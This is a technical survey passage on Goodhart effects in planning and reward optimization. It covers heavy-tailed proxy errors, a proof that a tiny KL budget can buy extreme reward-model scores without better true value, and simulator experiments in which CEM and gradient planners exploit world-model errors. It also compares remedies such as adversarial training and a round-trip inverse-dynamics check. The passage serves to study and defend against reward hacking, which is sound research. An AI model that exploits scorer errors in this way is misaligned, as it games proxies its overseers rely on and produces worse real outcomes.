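The more useful case for a planner has plans and errors that both vary. Suppose that the true value $V$ of a random plan and the error $X$ in its score are independent standard normal variables, and that the score is $U = V + X$. The best-scoring of 10 plans then has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, these averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The disappointment, meaning the gap between score and true value, roughly doubles, but so does the true value, so the larger search is clearly better.

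Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, derive the general formula. Let $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ be the standard deviations of value and error, and let $\kappa_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for $n = 10$ and 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \kappa_n \sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{value}] = \frac{\kappa_n\, \sigma_V}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_X^2/\sigma_V^2}}.$$

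The ratio of the variances, $\sigma_X^2/\sigma_V^2$, determines how much the errors reduce the possible gain. Among 1,000 candidates, a perfect scorer would find a plan worth 3.24. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the values, the winner scores about 10 and is worth about 1. Even then, each additional candidate slightly raises the winner's expected value, so in this model extra search may waste computation but doesn't make the expected result worse.

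The same model also gives a correction. A plan with score $u$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u,$$

so in the standard example a chooser should simply halve every score. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points to a second article, published a year after theirs, that uses the same approach. Halving every score removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change if the chooser knows that some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan B scores 4 with an error variance of 3. With a value variance of 1, A is worth 1.5 on average and B only 1, so the plan with the lower score is the better choice. Methods of pessimistic selection apply a harsher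 discount of the same kind. Ben-Haim's objection is that the chooser has to get these probability distributions from somewhere.

### Heavy-tailed errors

These reassuring results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$ as $x$ grows. Power laws are the standard example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

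Suppose half of all plans are good (value 1) and half are bad (value 0). A planner picks at random among the plans whose score exceeds some threshold. The table gives the share of those plans that are good, for three distributions of the error.

| Distribution of the error $X$ | Score above 3 | Score above 10 | Score above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 94% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Exponential, $\Pr(X > x) = e^{-x}$ | 73% | 73% | 73% |
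| Power law, $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-2.5}$ for $x \ge 1$ | 73% | 57% | 51% |

To pass a threshold of 100, a good plan needs an error above 99 and a bad plan needs an error above 100. If the errors are normally distributed, the good plan is vastly more likely to pass. Under the power law, the two plans are almost equally likely to pass, so passing gives almost no evidence about whether a plan is good.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. If the error is independent of the value, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, then

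$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Under extreme selection, the chosen plan may be no better on average than a random one. But if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the chosen plan's expected value grows without limit as selection becomes more extreme.

The decline can begin early, even with an excellent proxy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) plot a case in which the true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with a standard deviation 1/256 of the value's. The proxy's correlation with the true value is above 0.99999. As selection tightens, the expected true value rises, then drops sharply to the level of a random choice. For power-law errors, they suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 becomes counterproductive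 when selecting less than about the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They attribute the drop to how far plans overshoot the threshold. A worse plan needs a larger error to pass, and when errors follow a power law, plans that need larger errors also tend to overshoot by more. So among the plans that pass, the worst have the highest scores on average, and raising the threshold further removes the good plans first.

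With independent errors, the expected value ends at the average but doesn't go below it. Extreme selection can be worse than random choice only if the error depends on the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance for every plan, but its tail is heavier for worse plans. As selection tightens, the expected value falls toward minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another case, in which values average 1 and cannot fall below 0. The expected value of plans scoring above $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, so for $b = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts the value to a quarter. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail, so in this construction a lighter tail makes the value fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

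A squared-distance cost can't fall below zero, so no plan can get an arbitrarily good score. Errors can still be large, because a plan with a true cost of 100 may have a predicted cost of 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss the case where the proxy has a limited range but the true goal does not. The plans with the worst true results then have the largest errors in their favor, and this kind of dependence makes strong selection harmful. They call this part of their argument speculative, since their theorems on independent errors no longer apply. A learned critic with no limit on its output could have heavy-tailed errors in the ordinary sense.

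### Why a KL limit can fail

Developers who optimize a language model against a learned score usually limit how far its behavior may move from that of the original model. They measure the move by the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the original probability of answer $x$ and $P(x)$ the new one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. By the usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, taking the best of 10 answers uses about 1.4 nats and taking the best of 1,000 uses about 5.9. The limit is supposed to keep the model near the kind of answer on which the scorer is accurate. A planner could have a similar limit, with recorded behavior as $Q$.

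Kwa and colleagues prove that no such limit bounds the score if the scores under $Q$ are heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some $P$ reaches the target within the budget. To construct it, take a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. Each of them scores more than $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average score, whatever $t$ is. The cost is at most

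$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\Pr_Q(\text{score} > t)}.$$

Take $c = 10$ and suppose that the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The new model's divergence from the old one is then about 0.16 nats with $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.0003 nats with $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 nats for any large $t$. In the heavy-tailed case, the new model can behave like the old one 99.999% of the time and produce an answer with an extremely high score the rest of the time. This makes its average score much higher but hardly changes its average true value.

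The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents this particular failure. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 answers generated by a Llama model were roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by only two or three hundredths of a point. Their search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible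 sequences, so it couldn't rule out rarer exploits.

### How much search a given amount of data supports

A scorer trained on more data should withstand a stronger search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about people's preferences a scorer must contain to be safe under unlimited optimization. The paper's agent knows exactly how its actions lead to outcomes and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward, so in planning terms it has a perfect world model and a flawed cost function.

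They compare this agent with one that knows nothing, such as a robot running an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. An outcome is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set no higher than what the ignorant agent achieves. If the proxy is to keep the expected result above that threshold, the information it carries about the true reward, in bits, must be at least

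$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - \epsilon}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that reflects how badly things go when a capable agent optimizes an arbitrary reward. The number $p$ is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome that is easiest to bring about. A small $p$ raises the requirement because any one safe outcome the proxy identifies may turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify many.

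With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by assuming far more extreme values. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome takes that much information only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem also treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups.

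Limited optimization can also be provably better than none. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information, there is a proxy and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the ignorant agent. The proof doesn't specify that level.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar model to estimate it. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$, which here measures how far training data carry over from one prompt to another. The scorer learns from $M$ comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and the optimized model may move at most $K$ nats from the original. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

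$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit in $K$ arises because large gains require large changes in the probabilities of the answers. The limit in $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The largest possible gain is therefore the best of $2pM$ normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and scorers that come within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy comparisons.

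They conclude that developers should set the budget $K$ at about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If a scorer has learned from 300,000 comparisons and 1% of the answers in them suit a given prompt, the budget is about 8 nats, equivalent to taking the best of roughly 8,000 answers. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. If $p = 1$, raising the maximum gain by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

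In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges and compared pairs of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they picked the answer that the trained scorer rated highest among $N$ and recorded the highest true reward reached at any $N$. For the smallest scorer, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and a straight line in $M$ 57.1%. The experiment therefore shows that returns to data diminish very quickly, but for the smallest scorer it can't distinguish the predicted law from a plain logarithm. With the larger scorers and noise-free labels, the predicted law did fit significantly better.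 The experiment tested the height of the peak but not the rule for setting $K$, which would require an estimate of $p$.

The formula predicts that the true reward plateaus beyond $K = \log(pM)$, and the bound does not imply that it then falls. The ideal scorer in the proof scores each answer by its expected reward given the data, so it has no errors that a search could exploit on average. A neural network trained on the same comparisons has no such guarantee, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton did measure declines.

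The KL divergence can also measure a planner's optimization pressure. Suppose a plan consists of ten numbers and CEM narrows the spread of each to a hundredth of its starting value. The narrowing alone produces a divergence of about 41 nats. Matching it by simple random sampling would take around $10^{18}$ candidates, and a budget of that size would require a similarly enormous number of training comparisons. The analogy exaggerates the danger because the model assumes every option is unrelated to the rest, while much of the narrowing only separates nearly identical plans with nearly the same value.

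### A bound for JEPA world models

None of these results mentions a world model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, connect the training error of a JEPA, the type of world model that LeCun favors, to the quality of the plans made with it. They measure quality by regret, the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible action minus the probability with the action that the planner chose. For plans of one step, they prove that

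$$\text{expected regret} \le 2c_0 \max_a \sqrt{R(a)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the world model's error for action $a$, and $c_0$ depends on how common the starting states and goals are in the data.

Developers usually check a world model by its average error on held-out recordings. Suppose a robot has 100 possible actions, and the model's error is 0.01 for 99 of them and 1 for the last. If that last action makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps, the average error is about 0.0101, and the model looks excellent. But a planner can choose the rare action as easily as any other, so the bound uses the maximum error, which makes the bound ten times larger than the average error would suggest.

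The theorem takes the maximum over actions only, and for each action, $R(a)$ is an average over the states in the training data. An action that the model predicts well in most states, but very badly when the gripper is near the edge of the table, can therefore have a small $R(a)$. To bound the damage from a search that can steer toward such states, a theorem would have to take the maximum over states as well. With continuous actions, no finite set of recordings can directly measure even the maximum over actions.

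For plans of $T$ steps, the bound is $2Tc_3\sqrt{\max_a R(a)}$, which grows in proportion to the horizon $T$. This version assumes that each action has exactly one possible result in each state. The constant $c_3$ is the largest value of $\sqrt{w(x_g \mid a)/w(x_0)}$, where $w(x_0)$ is the frequency of the starting state and $w(x_g \mid a)$ is the frequency of the goal as a result of action $a$. If some goal is 10,000 times as common as some starting state, $c_3$ is at least 100. Regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the bound may guarantee nothing for rare starting states. In the paper's test on a simulated block-pushing task, success with a standard model fell from 64% at a horizon of 25 to 6.7% at 75. This is consistent with the bound, though longer tasks are also harder in themselves.

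### Errors that depend on the plan

The guarantees for light-tailed errors all assume that a plan's error is unrelated to its value, which is implausible for a learned model. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which plan values follow a standard normal distribution. Scores are exact for plans with values below −1 or above 1, but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre plans in between. The errors average zero at every value, and none is heavy-tailed. Yet the highest scores come from mediocre plans with large positive errors, so under extreme selection the expected value of the chosen plan returns to zero, the average over all plans.

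Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze normal values and errors that are correlated. If $a$ is the variance of the value, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance, the expected value of plans scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

They assume that values vary more than errors do, in which case the expected value keeps rising with $m$. Without this assumption, the expected value can fall as $m$ rises. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is $-m/4$, so plans with higher scores are worse on average, even though values and errors are normally distributed.

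In planning, the dependence probably comes from unfamiliarity, because odd plans are more likely to fail and the world model is less accurate about them. Suppose that 99% of candidates are familiar plans, with an average value of 0 and an error of standard deviation 0.1. The other 1% are odd plans, with an average value of −3 and an error of standard deviation 3. Values vary with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and all the distributions are normal. The best-scoring of 10 plans is nearly always a familiar one, with a true value of about 1.5. The best-scoring of a million is nearly always an odd one, with a score of about 9 but a true value of about −1.8, far below the average of about 0 for a plan picked at random.

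A planner that could recognize the odd plans would avoid this, because an odd plan with a score of 9 still has an expected value of −1.8. Whether it is safe to choose by score therefore depends on whether the planner can also tell which plans are odd. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between an answer's error and its quality also explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. They don't know why answers with large errors should also be bad ones.

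## Experiments that run the plan and compare predicted with real cost

With a simulator, researchers can measure how often a planner chooses a plan that scores well only because its predicted cost is wrong. They run the search, record the cost that the world model predicts for the chosen plan, then execute the plan and compute the same cost from the final image. Agrawal, LeCun and colleagues made this comparison for gradient-based planning in December 2025 and revised their paper in October 2026. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, November 2026) makes it for CEM and MPPI.

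Both groups used small simulated tasks in which an agent must reproduce the situation shown in a goal image. In Wall and TwoRoom, it moves through a door between two rooms. In PointMaze, it pushes a ball through a maze, and in PushT, it pushes a T-shaped block into place. In Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to a target, and in Cube, it uses a robot arm to move a cube. A plan usually covers 25 time steps, split into five blocks of five.

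The world models are public. DINO-WM predicts the features of DINOv2, an image encoder that stays fixed while the predictor is trained. LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared many encoders, predictors and planners in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and then built a third model, JEPA-WM. For planning, they recommended CEM over two gradient methods and over NeverGrad, a library of gradient-free optimizers. LeCun co-authored all three models, and planning with each one minimizes the latent distance to a goal. The tests therefore apply to the kind of system he proposes, though at a very small scale and without any guardrail costs.

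### The model-simulator gap

The model-simulator gap is the difference between a plan's cost as predicted by the world model and its real cost in the simulator. The gap helps distinguish two failures that both produce a high real cost. If gradient descent gets stuck at a poor plan, the predicted cost is also high, so the gap is small. If the predicted cost is low, the gap is large, and the search has found an error in the model.

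On PointMaze, Agrawal and colleagues found that gradient-based planning lowered the predicted cost but not the real cost. CEM showed almost no gap between the two on the same task. This is probably because a gradient planner follows the network's slope and can end up in a narrow dip that exists only in the network's predictions. CEM averages the 30 best of 300 samples, and a narrow dip will seldom contain many of them.

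The paper also measures the model's error one step at a time:

$$\Delta_t = \left\| f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \right\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ encode the simulator's real states before and after action $a_t$. Every step starts from a real state, so errors cannot build up along the rollout. On PushT, the original DINO-WM still made larger errors on sequences from the gradient planner than on the expert demonstrations in its training data. A developer who tested the model only on demonstrations would have overestimated its accuracy in use.

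With the original model, the gradient planner reached the goal in 68% of 50 PointMaze trials, against 92% for CEM. The system executed only the first action of each plan before observing the result and planning again, up to ten times, but this did not make up for the faulty searches. Some of the failures may have occurred because the gradient planner got stuck, not because it exploited the model's errors, and success rates alone do not distinguish the two causes.

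### Retraining the model for its planner

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM. In one, online world modeling, they ran the gradient planner from recorded starting points, executed its plans in the simulator and trained the model on what happened. Robotics researchers call this general approach dataset aggregation. It requires a simulator or a real robot, and simulating 25 steps of Wall took about 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the same rollout in the world model.

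Adversarial world modeling needs no simulator. It takes recorded transitions and changes the latent state and the action slightly, in whatever direction makes the model's prediction worst. The model then trains on these altered inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{|\delta_z| \le \epsilon_z,\; |\delta_a| \le \epsilon_a} \left\| f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \right\|^2.$$

The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ are small fractions of the spread of latent states and actions in the data. Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, so the researchers start from a small random change and take one step of the fast gradient sign method, which is also used to attack image classifiers. Taking two or three smaller steps took longer and gave no consistent improvement.

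The target $z_{t+1}$ remains the recorded next state, even though the altered action would lead to a slightly different one. Training on these small, deliberate errors makes the model's predictions change more smoothly around the recorded trajectories, so a gradient has fewer false dips in predicted cost to follow. Large changes to the latent state made planning worse, and the researchers suspect that such changes destroy the state's meaning.

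The table gives success rates from the revised paper. The first three columns of results use gradient-based planning.

| Task | Original model | Online world modeling | Adversarial world modeling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own corrected trajectories helped on PointMaze but made no difference on PushT or Wall. Adversarial training helped on all four tasks. It also more than doubled the score for pushing a rope into shape, from 17.7 to 39.5 out of 100, which equaled CEM's score. With LeWM, it raised success from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall. Each DINO-WM rate comes from 50 trials. The rise from 34 to 49 successes on PointMaze is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but the margin over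 CEM's 46 could easily be chance. The gradient planner matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time, and this speed is the main practical benefit.

Agrawal and colleagues infer that the gap is not necessarily caused by poor data coverage, the usual explanation, in which a planner reaches situations missing from the training data. Online world modeling mostly failed even though it adds those situations, while adversarial training worked by adding only slightly distorted copies of situations the data already covered. These results fit a different explanation, that the network's predictions are not smooth enough even near familiar data.

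The weak result for online world modeling is also relevant to LeCun's plan to correct a model whenever an outcome differs from its prediction. After each correction, the planner searches again and can find a different error. In this experiment, online world modeling made only one pass over the corrected trajectories (500 to 6,000, depending on the task), so more rounds of correction might have worked better.

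### What happens when CEM keeps searching

Tian and colleagues tested the planner that had looked robust. They ran the standard CEM search with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and after every round they executed the current plan from the same starting state. They did not replan during execution, so each result reflects only one search.

On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. On the three tasks studied most closely, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 over 30 rounds, but the true cost stopped improving early. Boney and colleagues described a similar case in 2019, with a model that used exact states instead of images.

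LeWM's success rate fell much less, from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, with 200 problems in each environment.

An average success rate can hide problems that the planner solves in one round but fails in a later one, because it may solve others in the meantime. The paper therefore reports an adversarial rate, which is the share of problems solved after at least one round that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

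This rate can overstate exploitation, because a plan that ends near the edge of the goal region may land inside it once by luck, and the test would then count a later near miss as a lost problem. Such luck cannot explain most of the losses on Wall, because the rate fell to 5% once the researchers corrected a fault in the training data. The failing plan also had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful plan in all 61 Wall problems where they could compare the two.

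To see how the search went wrong, they executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared predicted with true costs. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the true cost, but at round 20 only 44% did. Under the previous section's simple model of independent normal errors, the variance of the errors would be about a fifth of the variance of the true costs at round 10 and greater than it at round 20.

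CEM helps cause this shift. As it narrows its samples, the candidates become more alike and their real costs differ less. If the model's errors don't shrink as quickly, they affect the ranking more. In the simple model this would only slow the improvement, but on Wall the plans got worse. This suggests that the errors depended on the plans and that the search was moving toward plans with larger errors.

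The full test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The last two columns show how often the final plan succeeded, first with the ordinary planner and then with the round-trip check, a remedy described below.

| Model, task and planner | Solved at some round | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Success | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
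| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
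| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the averaged plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan, which the released planner executes.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the planner needs repair in the first seven cases in the table and is sound in the other six. Those seven include all three world models and both planners, but four of them are on Wall. The same CEM procedure lost half its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze with DINO-WM.

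### Detecting a bad plan from its prediction

One defense is to reject plans that look unlike the training data. Novelty scores proposed for world models rate how unusual a predicted trajectory is. Tian and colleagues tested whether such scores could separate failing plans from successful ones on problems that CEM had already solved. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

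The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the size of the planned actions were as high as 0.63 on Wall, where many bad plans used unusually large actions, but no higher than 0.56 on Cube, where they did not.

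The search explains much of this failure. CEM selects plans whose predicted endings resemble the goal image, which is an ordinary view of the task. On Cube, the predicted endings of 95% of the failing plans were as close to the training data as real images are. On Wall, this was true of all but one failing plan. The model's error was in predicting that the planned actions would lead to these normal-looking endings.

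This finding limits LeCun's suggestion that a planner could avoid uncertain parts of the space, at least if the planner measures uncertainty by how familiar the predicted state looks. It does not rule out other measures, such as disagreement between several models.

### Checking the actions against the predicted states

The round-trip check uses information that the novelty scores do not use. A plan contains both actions and the states that the model predicts for them, so a second network, called an inverse-dynamics model, can estimate which actions would connect those states. If a plan contains a large push but its predicted states show only a small movement, the actions and predicted states are inconsistent.

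DINO-WM and LeWM predict one latent state for every five actions, which complicates the comparison. An agent that steps right and then up ends in the same place as one that steps up and then right, so the states before and after the five actions can show the total movement but not the order of the steps. On TwoRoom, a network given only those two states explained 96% of the variation in the sum of the five actions, but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average.

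Tian and colleagues therefore compare sums. Let $s(a_t)$ be the sum of the actions in block $t$, and let $g$ be the inverse-dynamics network. The penalty for a plan of $H$ blocks is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_t \left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2,$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\tilde C(a) = C(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(C)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. Dividing by $\sigma(r)$ and multiplying by $\sigma(C)$ puts the penalty on the same scale as the predicted cost, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

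The penalty only has to change the ranking of plans, not detect every bad one. If a bad plan's predicted cost is 0.4 lower than a good plan's, the planner will still choose the good plan as long as the bad plan's weighted penalty is more than 0.4 higher. The penalty can therefore work even if no fixed threshold separates good plans from bad ones across different problems.

The inverse-dynamics network is small. It trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and the world model needed no retraining. Planning took 0.2% longer on Wall and 3.1% longer on Cube.

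*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, July 2026) had introduced a closely related method. It also infers actions from predicted transitions and adds the mismatch to the planning cost, but it compares individual actions instead of sums. Across four world models and six tasks, including deformable objects and visual navigation, ACID improved planning and could match the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation. ACID and the round-trip check have the same target when a model predicts a state after every action, so the difference matters for models that predict a state only after several actions.

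The check raised success in all seven settings with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was statistically significant in five of them. With JEPA-WM on Wall, MPPI's success rate rose from 56% to 94%. The gain on Reacher was only four percentage points, probably because the forces on a jointed arm do not add up over five steps the way movements across a floor do.

In five of the six settings with a low rate, success was lower with the check, falling from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on PushT. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners. A developer therefore has to run the test first, on about 50 problems. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it means returning to the same starting state up to 30 times and carrying out plans that might be dangerous.

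### The remedies compared on Wall

All the success rates in the next table are for CEM with DINO-WM on the same 148 Wall problems, without replanning.

| Remedy | Success | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | none |
| Clipping actions to the range in the training data | 52% | the range of recorded actions |
| Stopping the search early | 56% | separate problems for choosing when to stop |
| Penalizing disagreement in an ensemble | 61% | four more trained predictors |
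| Checking individual actions, as in ACID | 64% | an inverse-dynamics network |
| Round-trip check on summed actions | 76% | an inverse-dynamics network |
| Retraining with corrected position labels | 82% | knowledge of the error in the data |

Clipping actions to the normal range is simple, and on Wall it lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions had been outside that range. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly, and limits on single actions cannot exclude such sequences. Clipping also reduced success on Cube and TwoRoom.

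Early stopping cannot do better than the peak of the curve, which was only 56% on Wall. CEM solved 82% of the problems at some round, but the round varied by problem, so there was no single stopping point at which all of them were solved. Tripling the number of candidates per round did not help either, giving 45%.

The ensemble penalized plans on which its five predictors disagreed. Its 61% is clearly an improvement, but the predictors had all learned from data with the same fault, so the penalty would tend to miss errors they shared.

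The figure for individual actions is only a partial test of ACID, because Tian and colleagues used ACID's target and published weight with their own network. They argue that a more elaborate network could not do better, because the states lack the information it would need.

The round-trip check is itself a learned network, so a planner that minimizes its penalty can exploit its errors too. When the researchers doubled the search from 30 rounds to 60, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still far better than the 28% without it. On Cube, success with the check rose slightly with the longer search, from 79% to 82%.

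### A labeling error behind the worst case

The high adversarial rate on Wall came from a mismatch in the released training data: the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and reached a normal validation loss, so ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. Its position predictions underestimated each movement by half, and CEM exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

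Tian and colleagues corrected the positions with the simulator and trained the model further on them. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 39% to 82%. Success was similar, at 85%, when they corrected the positions from the images alone. The same extra training on the faulty positions gave only 42% success on 50 problems, which confirms that the corrected positions caused the improvement.

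The peak at 56% and the fall to 39% are therefore poor estimates of how CEM would perform with a properly trained world model. They do show how a planner responds to an unnoticed systematic error, and large robot datasets probably contain such errors. The fault in the Wall data also can't explain why LeWM lost 47% of its solved problems on Reacher, which has nothing to do with that data. The paper doesn't trace the cause.

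A change to LeWM's TwoRoom model gives another reason not to rely on validation loss, the usual measure of quality. After the researchers re-estimated some of the network's internal statistics, the loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but planning did not improve. The success rate of CEM's final plan went from 77% to 76%, and the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, both small changes.

### Replanning, and the agreement on PointMaze

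In practice, most of these systems observe the result of a plan and then plan again. On Wall, a second plan brought plain CEM to 88%, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. That comparison follows the released protocol, which stops each search after 10 rounds, close to the peak, so the 88% reflects early stopping as well as replanning. It doesn't measure how well replanning would repair the damage from full 30-round searches.

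Replanning helped less on Cube, where plain CEM reached 70% and CEM with the check reached 81%. A dropped cube is harder to recover from than a wrong turn. Even on Wall, the check saved time, since the first plan succeeded in 66% of problems with it and 54% without it. This would matter in settings where a first failure has serious consequences.

The number of rounds may also explain part of an older discrepancy. In the first version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the published success rate of 74% for a single CEM plan on Wall and got 32%. The revised version lists 30 rounds for CEM, and Tian and colleagues got 39% at that point. Tian and colleagues did not reach 74% at any round, so the number of rounds cannot explain the whole discrepancy.

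The two studies agree on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and real cost for CEM with DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of 0%, with success on all 50 problems. The gradient planner did have a large gap on PointMaze, which suggests that the model had exploitable errors even though CEM did not exploit them. CEM's losses on Wall and Reacher also show that it is not safe in general.

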